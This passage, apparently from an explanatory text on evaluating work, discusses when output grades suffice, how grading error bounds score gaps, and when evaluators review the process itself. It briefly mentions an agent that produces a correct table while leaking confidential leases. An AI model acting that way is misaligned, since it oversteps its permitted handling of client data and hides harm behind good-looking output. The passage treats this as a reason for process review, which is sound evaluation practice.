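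No statistical method can correct mistakes that the thorough reviewer also makes, so the reviewer needs the leases and enough time to read them.

### Choosing what to review

Output grades are enough when the grader can check everything the client cares about. They can also be enough when the grader makes mistakes, if the gap between two groups' scores is too large for those mistakes to explain. Suppose two groups do equally good work, and the grader's rates of passing bad work and failing good work each differ by at most 5 points between the groups. Grading error then can't create a gap of more than 5 points. So if thorough reviews of a sample support those limits, a 15-point gap in a large test is good evidence that one group does better work. If the quick grader is close to guessing, the evaluator should report only the thorough reviews, even if there are few of them.

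An evaluator needs to review the process when a good output can hide something the client cares about. For example, a security review that reports no flaws may have missed some, and an agent that produced a correct table may have leaked the leases. The process also matters when the client plans to give the worker different tasks, because the same lucky guesses might fail on them. If a program can easily check a critical rule, the evaluator can run that check on every task and have experts review only a random sample.

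Neither kind of grading works for tasks like those in Ouchi's research laboratory, or perhaps for the memo on leaving the high street. Thorough review can't correct for error here, because the reviewer doesn't know the answer either. An evaluator can sometimes build a similar task with a known answer, for example by planting errors in the accounts behind the memo. This would test whether the worker notices errors, but not whether the advice is wise. To judge the advice, the evaluator may have to wait for the consequences of many such decisions.
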